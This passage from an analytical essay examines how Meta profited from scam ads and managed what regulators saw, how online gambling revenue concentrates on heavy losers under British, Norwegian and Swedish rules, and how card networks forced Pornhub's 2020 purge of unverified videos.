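| 2026 | 6% (target) | $243 billion (assumed) | $14.6 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% (target) | $296 billion (assumed) | $17.2 billion |

On these assumptions, Meta could meet every target and still earn more from prohibited ads in 2027 than in 2024. Meta planned to cut these ads' share of revenue by 2.8 percentage points in the first year but only 0.2 in the last, which suggests it expected the share to settle at a little under 6%.

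Stone also told Reuters in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year. The fall in reports probably reflects some real improvement, but people may also stop reporting when nothing happens. According to a 2023 document, Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Meta has not published an updated violating share, which would measure progress better than a count of user reports.

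### China: a crackdown and its reversal

The best evidence on what enforcement could achieve comes from Meta's business in China. The Chinese government bars its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. These companies paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, 11% of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Its staff believed that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms came from China.

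Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies, which resell access to smaller ones, so it often doesn't know who the final advertiser is. It pays the large agencies a commission of roughly 10% and gives their accounts special protection. Meta often takes down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as its software flags it, but a flagged ad from a protected account keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience. One official partner, Yinolink, advertised on its website that its clients were 80% less likely to be suspended.

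In 2024 Meta set up a team to fight fraud from China. During the second half of the year, prohibited ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Then, according to a late 2024 document, the team was "asked to pause" its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

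Stone gave a different account, saying that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus reports that Stone also said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud. Reuters could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had said.

The episode resembles an experiment in which Meta stepped up enforcement and then cut it back, and the violating share fell and then rose. The share halved within six months, so the earlier 19% was not the lowest level Meta's technology could reach. The rebound is harder to interpret because Meta both ended the team and readmitted agencies, while scammers everywhere were adopting new tools. There was also no comparison group. The drop came in the second half of the year, when honest retailers spend heavily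 for the Christmas shopping season. That alone would lower the violating share somewhat, but it could hardly account for a drop of ten percentage points.

The crackdown cost Meta about 10% of its Chinese revenue, before counting what other advertisers paid for some of the freed space. That is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of the company's total revenue, roughly seven times the 0.15% that Meta later let its vetting team give up in early 2025.

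Meta's later choices in China suggest that it weighed this revenue directly. The company wanted to "unlock" revenue by readmitting agencies, and the newly verified ones brought in an annualized $240 million, half of it from ads that broke the rules. Stone said Meta stopped admitting new agencies again in late 2024 because of this misconduct. In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. After publication, Stone said Meta did this to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

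In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month, with more than three-quarters of that spending going through protected partner accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, another answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The team first checked that colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object, then proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

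Rob Leathern, who once ran business integrity at Facebook, told Lazarus that a platform can measure violations by partner and "just fire your worst-performing customers". Meta now pays agencies a lower commission if they bring in too many bad ads. A rule published in April 2026 also forbids developers and agencies to combine several advertisers in one ad account without Meta's approval (Medina 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). The rule could make Chinese accounts harder to resell if Meta enforces it.

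Competition does not seem to have forced Meta to be lenient with scam advertisers. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, reported that would-be abusers found TikTok stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks. An internal Meta review in April 2025 also concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

### Fines against revenue

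Meta's staff were certain that the company would be fined over scam ads, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as ads that impersonate a brand or a public figure. Staff concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Even if Meta paid $1 billion in fines every year, that would be only about a seventh of its income from these ads.

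According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more. Stone denied that this was company policy. He is right that a staff memo is not a policy, and this one doesn't show that executives chose to break the law because it was profitable, but it does show that someone did the calculation and found that it favored waiting.

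In one internal analysis, however, Meta estimated that possible European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than the $7 billion a year from high-risk ads. In 2025 Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks.

Taiwan carried out such a threat on a small scale. Before its new rules, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of the company's rules. After Meta was slow to comply with an earlier law, regulators demanded in 2024 that it verify every advertiser, and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the market than to disobey. Meta rushed to comply before the deadline. In all of 2025, Taiwan fined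 it only about $590,000, for four violations.

Taiwan's fine grew with every ad and had no ceiling, so it raised the cost of each violation, unlike the expected $1 billion in penalties. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. In Meta's tests, advertiser verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. These results aren't directly comparable because Taiwan also scans Meta's ads with its own AI system and runs a public reporting portal.

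Meta recovered much of the lost revenue from other countries. Fraudulent advertisers often target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often to people in the remaining countries. Staff noted that the harm moved to those countries too. Taiwan's rule therefore cost Meta less than the size of the blocked business suggests.

### Verification, and managing what regulators see

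Meta's staff discussed universal verification, which means checking every advertiser's identity, more than any other measure. They estimated that Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks. They put the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue (almost $8 billion in 2024) lost by blocking advertisers who would not verify. Google began gradually moving to universal verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

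In November 2024 Meta's policy staff proposed adopting verification voluntarily so that Meta could set the terms and timetable. They planned to announce it in 2025, but the company's leaders changed their minds. Meta instead took a stance described in the documents as "reactive only", under which it would accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. In October 2025, for example, Meta extended checks to certain advertisers whose ads reach people in Thailand, partly to comply with local guidelines, according to Hyde-Carter (2025), *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*.

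Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. Meta's data partly support him. In Taiwan, verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

Meta found that it could reduce pressure from regulators more cheaply by removing the scam ads they were likely to see. In Japan, staff learned that officials judged the company's performance by searching the Ad Library, a public database of its ads. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that turned up. They described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months the searches returned almost no scam ads, and Japan did not require verification. Meta then added the method to a "global playbook"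 for other countries, along with advice to offer voluntary measures and ask regulators for more time.

Stone replied that it is disingenuous to call the removal of scam ads misleading, since deleting an ad from the library also deletes it from Meta's platforms, and fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He is right that the ads are deleted from both, and the deletions did protect some users. But the library is a fair sample of Meta's ads only while Meta treats all ads alike. Once staff clean up the results of particular searches, those results no longer indicate how many scams remain. Cleaning up those searches lowers the expected fine and costs Meta much less than reducing fraud by the same amount everywhere.

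### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Meta changed course on verification in March 2026, pledging that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* (2026). Their share was 55% in 2024 and 70% by late 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* reports that the remaining tenth would come from low-risk businesses such as family shops. The pledge would take Meta most of the way to what staff had called a "black swan" in mid-2024. It came after the leaks and under pressure from several governments, and it is impossible to say which of them mattered most. A tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue is over $20 billion, more than the company's estimate for all prohibited ads, so the pledge's effect depends heavily on how carefully Meta decides which businesses are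 low-risk.

In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, asked Zuckerberg how much Meta invests in fighting fraud and how many people work on it.

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing Reuters' reporting. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, sued in Washington, D.C., in April 2026, accusing Meta of misleading users about its efforts against scams, according to KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* (2026). Santa Clara County in California sued in May, seeking civil penalties, an injunction and restitution for victims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). The county's lawyers still relied on the figure of about $7 billion a year, which dates from 2024.

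In October Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta on these allegations (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). The state is seeking a civil penalty for each violation of its deceptive trade practices law (Gestión, 2026, *Estado de Rhode Island demanda a Meta por permitir anuncios engañosos*). Because Meta shows high-risk ads 15 billion times a day, the size of any penalty would depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

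Private plaintiffs have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment schemes advertised on Facebook, ruling that federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In June 2026 another federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

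MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's argument that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content. No advertising company could promise that, but the Chinese crackdown suggests that halving the problem in a large market was possible. When victims can't recover their losses in court, Meta bears little of the cost.

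The most serious threat so far comes from the European Union. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission found that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and that Meta had not adapted its measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. It suggested advertiser verification, better reporting tools and more training for reviewers. ABC News reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and told the Associated Press it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in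 the past year.

If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be at least $12 billion, 12 times the penalties Meta's staff expected in 2024. Meta planned to reduce prohibited ads to 6% of revenue by the end of 2026. At that share, the maximum fine would equal roughly one year's revenue from those ads, though the conduct lasted several years.

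## Online gambling and its heaviest losers

Unlike Meta's scam advertisers, the heaviest losers at an online casino usually break no rule and harm mainly themselves. Gambling operators have to turn away only a few kinds of customer, such as children and people who have asked to be banned (known as self-exclusion). For everyone else, governments disagree widely about how much loss is too much. Belgium limits deposits to €200 a week on each site, while Finland's monopoly let customers lose €2,000 a month on online slots alone (Forrest and McHale, 2024, *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*).

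Online gambling platforms often ban or throttle customers who win too frequently, according to Kenneth Wilbur, a marketing professor quoted in a University of California news release (Clark, 2024). Operators can use the same records to identify customers who are losing heavily, but not to tell which of them can afford the losses.

### What surveys find

To estimate how much revenue comes from people with gambling problems, a researcher needs to know how much each customer lost and whether gambling is harming them. Surveys can cover both, but people are bad at reporting their losses. Operators' accounts and bank-card records give accurate sums but no direct evidence of harm.

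Many surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions on things like betting more than one can afford. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, and 3 to 7 indicates moderate risk. Some researchers count only the first group as problem gamblers and others count both, which greatly affects the result.

The *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024), which Connecticut's legislature required, classed 1.8% of adults as problem gamblers and attributed 21.5% of all legal gambling revenue to them. Their share was 12.4% for lotteries, 21.4% for online casinos, 36.6% for land-based casinos and 51% for sports betting. The trade publication Vixio reports that including people at risk, another 4.9% of adults, brings the share to nearly 71%. Volberg puts the problem gamblers' annual losses at about $400 million, or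 about $8,000 for each of the roughly 50,000 people Vixio reports.

Only 12% of the people invited to take the survey responded. The 1.8% is about 94 of the 5,239 respondents, and not all of them bet on sports, so a few large answers could change the 51% substantially.

A British panel shows how unstable such numbers can be. Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, surveyed people who bet on sports at least monthly. In autumn 2020, the 14.1% who scored 3 or more on the PGSI accounted for 43.5% of all spending. In the same survey, this group was 13.1% of the sample and accounted for 28.5% of spending in the three months before the pandemic. Football seasons and the end of lockdown may explain some of the jump. A handful of respondents may explain more. The roughly 420 high scorers in autumn reported spending about £500,000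 in total, and the survey included at least one answer of £100,000 or more, which would be a fifth of that total.

Both percentages also measure money staked, including winnings that people bet again, so neither is a share of operators' revenue. For online casinos, the high scorers' share of spending exceeded their share of players by more than 50 percentage points in both periods. When Wardle and colleagues removed the largest answers, the gap fell to 21.5 points.

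*Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers* (Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) explains why the share of spending that comes from problem gamblers differs so much between games. The share equals the proportion of gamblers who have a problem multiplied by how much each of them spends, on average, relative to the average gambler. The study compared surveys from France, Québec and Germany and counted everyone at moderate risk or worse as problem gamblers. The table gives its figures for France and Québec, with the spending ratio calculated from the other two columns.

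| Game | Problem gamblers among players | Spending per head, relative to average | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gambling, France | 4.8% | 8.4 times | 40.2% |
| All gambling, Québec | 2.7% | 11.3 times | 30.6% |
| Sports betting, France | 19.2% | 3.0 times | 58.5% |
| Sports betting, Québec | 8.0% | 2.0 times | 16.0% |
| Slot machines, Québec | 8.7% | 8.8 times | 76.3% |

Problem gamblers account for a large share of revenue from French sports betting because they make up almost a fifth of bettors, and from slot machines in Québec because each gambler with a problem spends so much. An operator can therefore lower that share by advertising to casual players, without reducing anyone's losses.

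Critics of these surveys have a strong case. Forrest and McHale cite an Australian test in which 514 customers of a betting site estimated their results for the past 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the actual figure. In their study of Ontario, Williams and Wood (2007) warned that the spending people report doesn't match operators' actual revenue.

The number of problem gamblers is disputed. According to the Racing Post's *Government says it will carefully consider results of controversial new gambling survey*, a new official survey in Britain found a rate of 2.5%, compared with 0.3% in the health surveys it replaced. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, tested one possible cause of the gap and found that mentioning gambling in the invitation raised reported participation by four percentage points, probably because people interested in gambling were more likely to reply.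 Surveys can also undercount problem gamblers, since people in serious trouble may hide their losses or not respond.

### What account and card records show

Forrest and McHale avoided relying on gamblers' memories by obtaining transactions for the year to June 2019 from seven British operators. Together they held 85.5% of the country's online betting market and 37.5% of its online casino, slots and bingo market. The sample contained 139,152 accounts and oversampled frequent players so that there were enough of them to study.

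The paper ranks accounts by money staked. Ranking by losses would have given the biggest losers more than 100% of revenue, because their losses also pay for other customers' winnings. The top 5% of accounts provided 66.9% of revenue, the top 1% 37.4%, and the bottom half 0.5%. The paper's averages imply that the seven operators took about £2.8 billion that year, or £275 per account. On that basis, the average account in the top 1% lost about £10,000, roughly a third of the median British household's disposable income, and the average account in the bottom half lost less than £3.

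This concentration also appears outside Britain. *New Study* (Rose, 2026) describes a study of 926,086 online casino players in six countries, in which the top 20% of American players made 95% of all bets by value. The figure for the British accounts was 96%.

The industry can fairly object that a heavy loser is not necessarily a problem gambler. Some are rich, and others choose to spend their money on gambling rather than on things like holidays. Australian research that Forrest and McHale cite found harm among only 7 to 12% of people who gambled above recommended limits. An account also shows only what a person does at one operator, so someone who gambles moderately at five operators may be in worse trouble than any one account suggests.

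Wealth probably doesn't explain most of the concentration, though. Fiedler and colleagues cite Canadian data in which the poorest fifth of households spent 2.2% of their income on gambling and the richest fifth 0.5%. They propose that regulators monitor the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone spends the same) to 1 (one person accounts for all the spending). Forrest and McHale reply that a product used by 1,000 people would score 0 whether they each spent £2 a week or £200.

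Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024), in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*, used card records, which cover many operators at once, to follow 717,724 Americans who had moved money to or from a gambling company between 2019 and 2023. Fewer than 5% withdrew more than they deposited. The median gambler lost $99 over the whole period, and the average gambler lost $633. About half of the operators' net revenue came from the top 3% of gamblers.

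Taylor and colleagues knew the incomes of about a third of the group. In the months when they gambled, 43% of these people spent on average more than 1% of their income, the limit that Canadian guidelines recommend, and 5.3% spent more than 10%. If months without gambling also count, about 0.4% spent more than 10% in a typical month of 2023. The records omit cash and payments through services such as PayPal, and they don't distinguish sports bets from casino games at companies that offer both.

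The gamblers who bring in the most revenue may not be the ones who suffer most. After states legalized online gambling, the share of people spending at least a tenth of their income on it rose about five times as much in the poorest third as in the richest third. Wilbur told Clark that the worst problems are probably among smaller, lower-income gamblers. Even if an operator stopped depending on its biggest spenders, many of these gamblers could still lose money they need.

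Operators could produce better estimates than any outsider, because they have data on customers' losses and could survey those customers about harm. The Gambling Commission has asked operators for such figures, but Wardle and colleagues report that the Commission treats the answers as confidential. When a member of the public asked what share of casino revenue comes from problem gamblers, the regulator replied that it held no such data (Gambling Commission's *Casino revenue from problem gamblers*).

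### VIP schemes

Many operators enroll their most valuable customers in VIP schemes, which offer bonuses, hospitality and personal account managers. The Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers* describes a Gambling Commission report on nine unnamed British operators, which came to light after a freedom of information request by the Guardian. At one operator, VIPs were 2% of customers and provided 83% of deposits. The Commission estimated that about 3,760 of the nine operators' 47,000 VIPs, or 8%, were likely to be problem gamblers.

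Industry commentators in SBC News' *Winning Post online VIP reliance exposed* (2020) doubted the 83% figure and calculated that the top 3% of customers provided 34% of deposits on average. They accepted, though, that at two operators the top 5% provided 60 to 80% of deposits. Deposits are also a poor measure of revenue, because customers withdraw some of what they deposit. In Taylor and colleagues' data, the average gambler withdrew more than half.

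If 8% of VIPs do have a gambling problem, closing every VIP account would shut out more than 11 customers without a problem for each one with a problem. That is a good reason to check VIPs individually, but it doesn't justify rewarding them without checks. Rewards may also work best on people with gambling problems. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of casino customers in which the 8% who showed signs of addiction were more than twice as responsive to promotions as the rest. An operator that keeps whichever bonuses test best would therefore tend to favor those that attract addicted gamblers.

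Smaller operators can depend on very few customers for their revenue. The campaign site Gambling Harm claims that the Australian bookmaker Betr earned more than half of its revenue from 20 customers (*Betr sportsbook used just 20 VIP gamblers for over half of revenue*). The site also reports that in July 2025 the American operator DraftKings settled with a Pennsylvania psychiatrist who said she had lost about $190,000.

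Britain tightened its rules on VIP schemes in September 2020 and threatened to ban the schemes if operators did not improve (Gambling Commission's *New rules to stamp out irresponsible ‘VIP customer’ practices* (2020)). The law firm CMS explains in *Gambling Commission publishes new guidance for VIP customers* that before making a customer a VIP, an operator must establish that the customer's spending is affordable and look for evidence of harm. A named senior executive is accountable for the scheme.

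The number of VIPs fell sharply, but most of the schemes survived. In February 2021 a government minister, Baroness Barran, told the House of Lords that VIP numbers had fallen by 70% since the regulator challenged the industry (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th February 2021*, 2021). In a later survey of 30 operators, 60% still ran a scheme, compared with 67% before the rules, and only one had closed its scheme because of them (Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring*). Neither figure measures how much former VIPs went on to lose, and customers who no longer get free bets and football tickets can still gamble on the same site.

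### Fines and the retreat from heavy spenders

Between 2017 and March 2023, the Gambling Commission imposed £188 million in penalties, typically because operators had failed to assess customers who were losing large amounts. In March 2023 it announced a record £19.2 million settlement with William Hill's businesses. One customer had opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks, and 331 people had been able to gamble at one of the group's companies after excluding themselves from another.

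When each company or type of gambling has its own self-exclusion list, someone on one list can still gamble elsewhere. Connecticut has three lists, with different exclusion periods, and Volberg recommends merging them. In her survey, only 18% of adults knew the state's self-exclusion programs existed.

The British penalties were small relative to revenue, averaging about £30 million a year, or less than 0.5% of the £6.4 billion that online operators alone took from customers in a year. Suppose a tenth of the top 1% of accounts at the seven operators, about 10,000 people, were suffering harm, and all the industry's fines were for failing to protect them. The operators would then bear a cost of about £3,000 per person a year, while each person lost about £10,000. By the threshold formula, such an operator makes more money by keeping the customer, even when it is certain of the harm. The comparison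 ignores tax and running costs, which narrow the gap.

Yet the largest British operators did cut back on high spending. Forrest and McHale cite a 2023 speech in which the head of the Gambling Commission reported that the number of customers losing more than £500 a month had fallen by 8%. At some operators, the proportion of slots players staking more than £50 a spin had nearly halved. One company had reduced the share of its income from high spenders from 19% to 5% in three years, although the speech did not define "high spending".

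Operators reported that revenue fell by about 16% even though they had more active accounts and took more bets. A 16% fall on the 2019 sample's £2.8 billion would be about £450 million a year, or 15 times the average annual fines. The end of lockdown probably explains part of the fall, but the regulator attributed it to operators' withdrawal from risky customers.

Forrest and McHale suggest two reasons for the retreat. First, fines had become larger and more frequent, and each one damaged the industry's reputation. Second, the government was reviewing gambling law between 2020 and 2022, and operators had reason to show they could police themselves before it imposed harsher rules. The second reason fits the numbers better, because strict limits on spending would threaten a large part of the industry's revenue.

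Operators say future growth will come from recreational players. That would be difficult, since the account data show that it would take more than 3,600 average accounts from the bottom half to replace one average account from the top 1%. Forrest and McHale think the companies may instead look for growth abroad, including in newly opened American states. If they do, part of the harm may move to countries with weaker rules.

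### Stake limits, financial checks and the levy

In April 2023, Britain's government proposed detailed financial checks on anyone who lost £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. An account losing £10,000 a year at a steady rate would exceed the 90-day limit, but the average account in the next 4% of customers, which lost about £2,000 a year, would not. The proposal was therefore aimed at roughly the group that provided 37% of revenue. The regulator began with lighter checks, and since February 2025 operators have had to look for public signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits reach £150 in 30 days.

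In April 2025 Britain also limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin, and in May it set a £2 limit for customers aged 18 to 24. The £5 limit slows losses. Online gaming operators kept about 4.2% of stakes in the Liverpool data, so a person who plays once every three seconds can expect to lose about £250 an hour at £5 a spin, compared with £2,500 at £50. But the limit does not cap total stakes or losses. The top 1% of slots players each staked at least £89,000 in a year, and someone betting £5 every three seconds could stake that much in about 15 hours.

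The gambling levy, also introduced in April 2025, requires licensed operators to help fund research, prevention and treatment. Online operators pay 1.1% of what they win from customers. The levy gives them almost no reason to refuse a heavy loser, because the rate is the same on every pound. In the illustrative threshold formula, cutting a $100 margin by 1.1% lowers a 50% threshold to 49.6%.

Britain introduced the stake limits and the checks within about a year of each other, then nearly doubled its tax on online casino games in April 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison of operators' revenue therefore can't isolate the effect of either measure.

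Governments also have a financial interest in the heaviest losers. New York takes 51% of online sports betting operators' taxable revenue and sets aside 1% of that money for uses that include helping problem gamblers, according to Taylor and colleagues. Volberg notes that Connecticut's spending on treatment and prevention is a small fraction of the $400 million that problem gamblers lose there each year. In Britain, bookmakers pay about 10% of their net revenue from British races to the sport. Forrest and McHale found that the top 1% of racing bettors, about 60,000 people, generated more than half of that revenue.

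### Loss limits and unlicensed sites

Norway's approach is stricter. Most legal gambling there belongs to Norsk Tipping, a state-owned monopoly, and almost all its customers have to register. In 2019 nobody could lose more than 20,000 kroner a month (about €1,700) across all its games, and the limit for customers under 21 was 2,000 kroner. Some games had tighter limits and compulsory breaks. Norsk Tipping has since lowered the 20,000-kroner limit.

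In *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 2019 losses of 39,995 randomly chosen customers. The table sets their results beside those for the British accounts, but the comparison is rough because Rossow and colleagues ranked people by losses and left out winners, while Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by stakes.

| | Top 1%, Britain | Top 1%, Norway | Top 5%, Britain | Top 5%, Norway |
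|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gambling | 37.4% | 17.9% | 66.9% | 39.5% |
| Sports betting | 34.9% | 30.8% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Online slots (in Norway, mostly slots) | 40.7% | 16.3% | 69.9% | 51.8% |

Norway's overall share is low largely because of its lotteries, which nine in ten customers play. The two countries have similar shares for sports betting, which suggests that the general limit does little to reduce concentration. One sports bettor in the sample lost 240,612 kroner in the year, almost exactly 12 times the monthly limit, but 99% of customers lost less than 42,000 kroner in total.

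The loss limit was lower on Multix, a gaming terminal in Norwegian kiosks and pubs, where customers could lose at most 2,700 kroner a month, or 32,400 a year. The largest loss in the sample was exactly 32,400 kroner, and everyone in the top 1% lost at least 31,900. That group provided only 5.8% of the game's revenue. The limit clearly reduced what Norsk Tipping could earn from its heaviest players on these terminals.

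It is harder to establish whether the limit held down customers' total gambling, because the records cover only Norsk Tipping's own games. In those records, a customer who reached the limit and moved to a foreign website looks the same as one who stopped. If the heaviest players had already moved to foreign sites, that could explain part of the low concentration in Norwegian online casino games.

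Sweden, which licenses private operators, temporarily capped deposits during the pandemic. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) examines account data from that period. Among all eligible customers, the share who were active was 2.9 percentage points below the reference level, and deposits were about €107 lower per player-day. Among customers who stayed in the panel throughout, activity was 0.5 points lower and deposits were €77 lower per player-day. The cap seems to have reduced how much committed customers deposited more than how often they played. The amounts are uncertain because the data include 944 player-days with recorded deposits above €50,000, all from 73 customers, and the payment records don't identify individual deposits.

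The industry usually objects that such limits drive gamblers to unlicensed sites. Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers* reports that Swedish trade groups blame tighter rules for the loss of big spenders to illegal sites. It adds that in Germany, where a €1,000 monthly deposit limit applies across all licensed betting sites, revenue from online slots and casino games has fallen since legalization. The decline could mean that people are gambling less or that they are gambling elsewhere. Trade groups have an interest in the second explanation, but it is plausible because unlicensed sites pay no gambling tax and can offer better odds.

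The design of a limit affects where blocked customers go. Belgium's limit applies to each site separately, so a customer who reaches it can open an account on another licensed site. Germany's limit is shared across licensed sites, so a customer who reaches it can continue only on unlicensed ones, which don't have to check affordability or honor self-exclusion. A heavy loser who moves to an unlicensed site may be worse off, while one who stops is much better off. Researchers could measure how many do each by following the same people's bank payments before and after a limit takes effect, provided the records also included foreign sites and electronic wallets.

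## Adult content platforms and the card networks

British gambling operators cut back on business from their heaviest losers mainly because of pressure from government. Pornhub changed because of pressure from Visa and Mastercard, which can stop a site's customers from paying by card. Any firm a company depends on, such as a card network, app store or web host, can impose a supplier cut-off by refusing to serve it.

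Pornhub is the best known of more than 100 sites owned by Aylo, which was called MindGeek until August 2023. The company's free sites earn money from advertising, and its pay sites charge subscriptions. Until December 2020, anyone could upload a video to the free sites without proving who they were, or that the people in it were adults who had agreed to its publication. MindGeek's rules banned videos of child sexual abuse and videos made or posted without consent, so the users who broke these rules were uploaders. The victims were mostly people who had never agreed to be on the site.

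### Ten days in December 2020

On December 4, 2020, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that Pornhub was "infested with rape videos". Pornhub called the accusations "irresponsible and flagrantly untrue", according to *Pornhub bans user uploads after abuse allegations*. But on December 8 it stopped unverified users from uploading and removed its download button, which had made it easy to repost deleted videos. On December 10, Visa and Mastercard said they would block card payments on the site (Fortune, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020).

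Starting on Sunday evening, Pornhub suspended every video uploaded by unverified users and kept only those from commercial partners and verified performers. Vice counted about 13.5 million videos before the suspensions, and BuzzFeed News reported 2.9 million by Monday afternoon.

The Tuesday change affected only new uploads. Pornhub took down four-fifths of its existing library only after it had lost card payments. The Tuesday change may also have been an attempt to prevent action by the card networks, since the press had already reported that both were investigating.

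The purge shows how much of Pornhub's audience had come for unverified videos. *Asymmetric content moderation in search markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared daily visits to 48 adult sites in eight countries with visits to non-adult sites. Visits to MindGeek's sites fell 41% within a month. The free sites stayed free, so these viewers didn't leave because they couldn't pay. Bad publicity may account for part of the loss, because the column and the purge came too close together to separate their effects. In August 2022 traffic was still about a third lower, at roughly 2.2 billion visits a month, according to The Irish Times' *Visa and Mastercard cut ties with ad arm of Pornhub owner MindGeek* (2022).

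MindGeek's subscription revenue fell from over $350 million in 2020 to over $250 million in 2021, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against Aylo, as MindGeek is now called. Semafor's *Inside Pornhub's finances*, drawing on documents for potential investors, reports that the card ban reduced expected 2022 earnings by as much as 40%.

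The card networks cut off only part of MindGeek's income, because they kept processing payments for advertising on Pornhub. Patriquin (2022), in *Despite consumer payments bans, credit-card companies still process Pornhub ad buys*, called that advertising the parent company's biggest source of revenue. That claim is hard to reconcile with Semafor's figure of $460 million for the company's total revenue in 2018, unless advertising revenue grew enormously over the next two years.

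### Fifteen flags and 39 seconds

The FTC and the state of Utah sued Aylo in September 2025 and filed a settlement at the same time, so no court has tested their allegations. But the complaint, which quotes internal emails and employee testimony, is the most detailed public account of how MindGeek handled reports of abuse.

The FTC alleges that from at least 2015 until May 2020, MindGeek reviewed a video only after more than 15 users had flagged it. By then, Pornhub had more than 700,000 videos with unreviewed flags. Staff began reviewing this backlog in June 2020 and had reviewed 70,000 videos by August. Of the reviewed videos that users had flagged as underage, staff removed 30% because they showed child sexual abuse. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) applies the 30% to all 70,000 videos, but the FTC's complaint does not support that.

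A video flagged for an underage performer therefore had roughly a 30% chance of containing a very serious violation, though the rate may have been lower in the rest of the backlog if staff reviewed the worst videos first. A moderator could have checked each video in minutes. In the threshold model, a company skips a check this cheap only if it gains almost nothing by identifying violators.

MindGeek told the public that moderators reviewed every upload. In 2019 each moderator got through an average of 750 videos and 1,400 photo albums in an eight-hour shift, which left at most 39 seconds per video. About 30% of the videos uploaded to Pornhub that year were longer than 10 minutes. MindGeek also limited how much moderators could remove from Pornhub's sister sites. In November 2019 the limit was 0.6% of uploads on YouPorn and 0.4% on RedTube. Like Meta's revenue limit, the cap applied even to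 correct removals.

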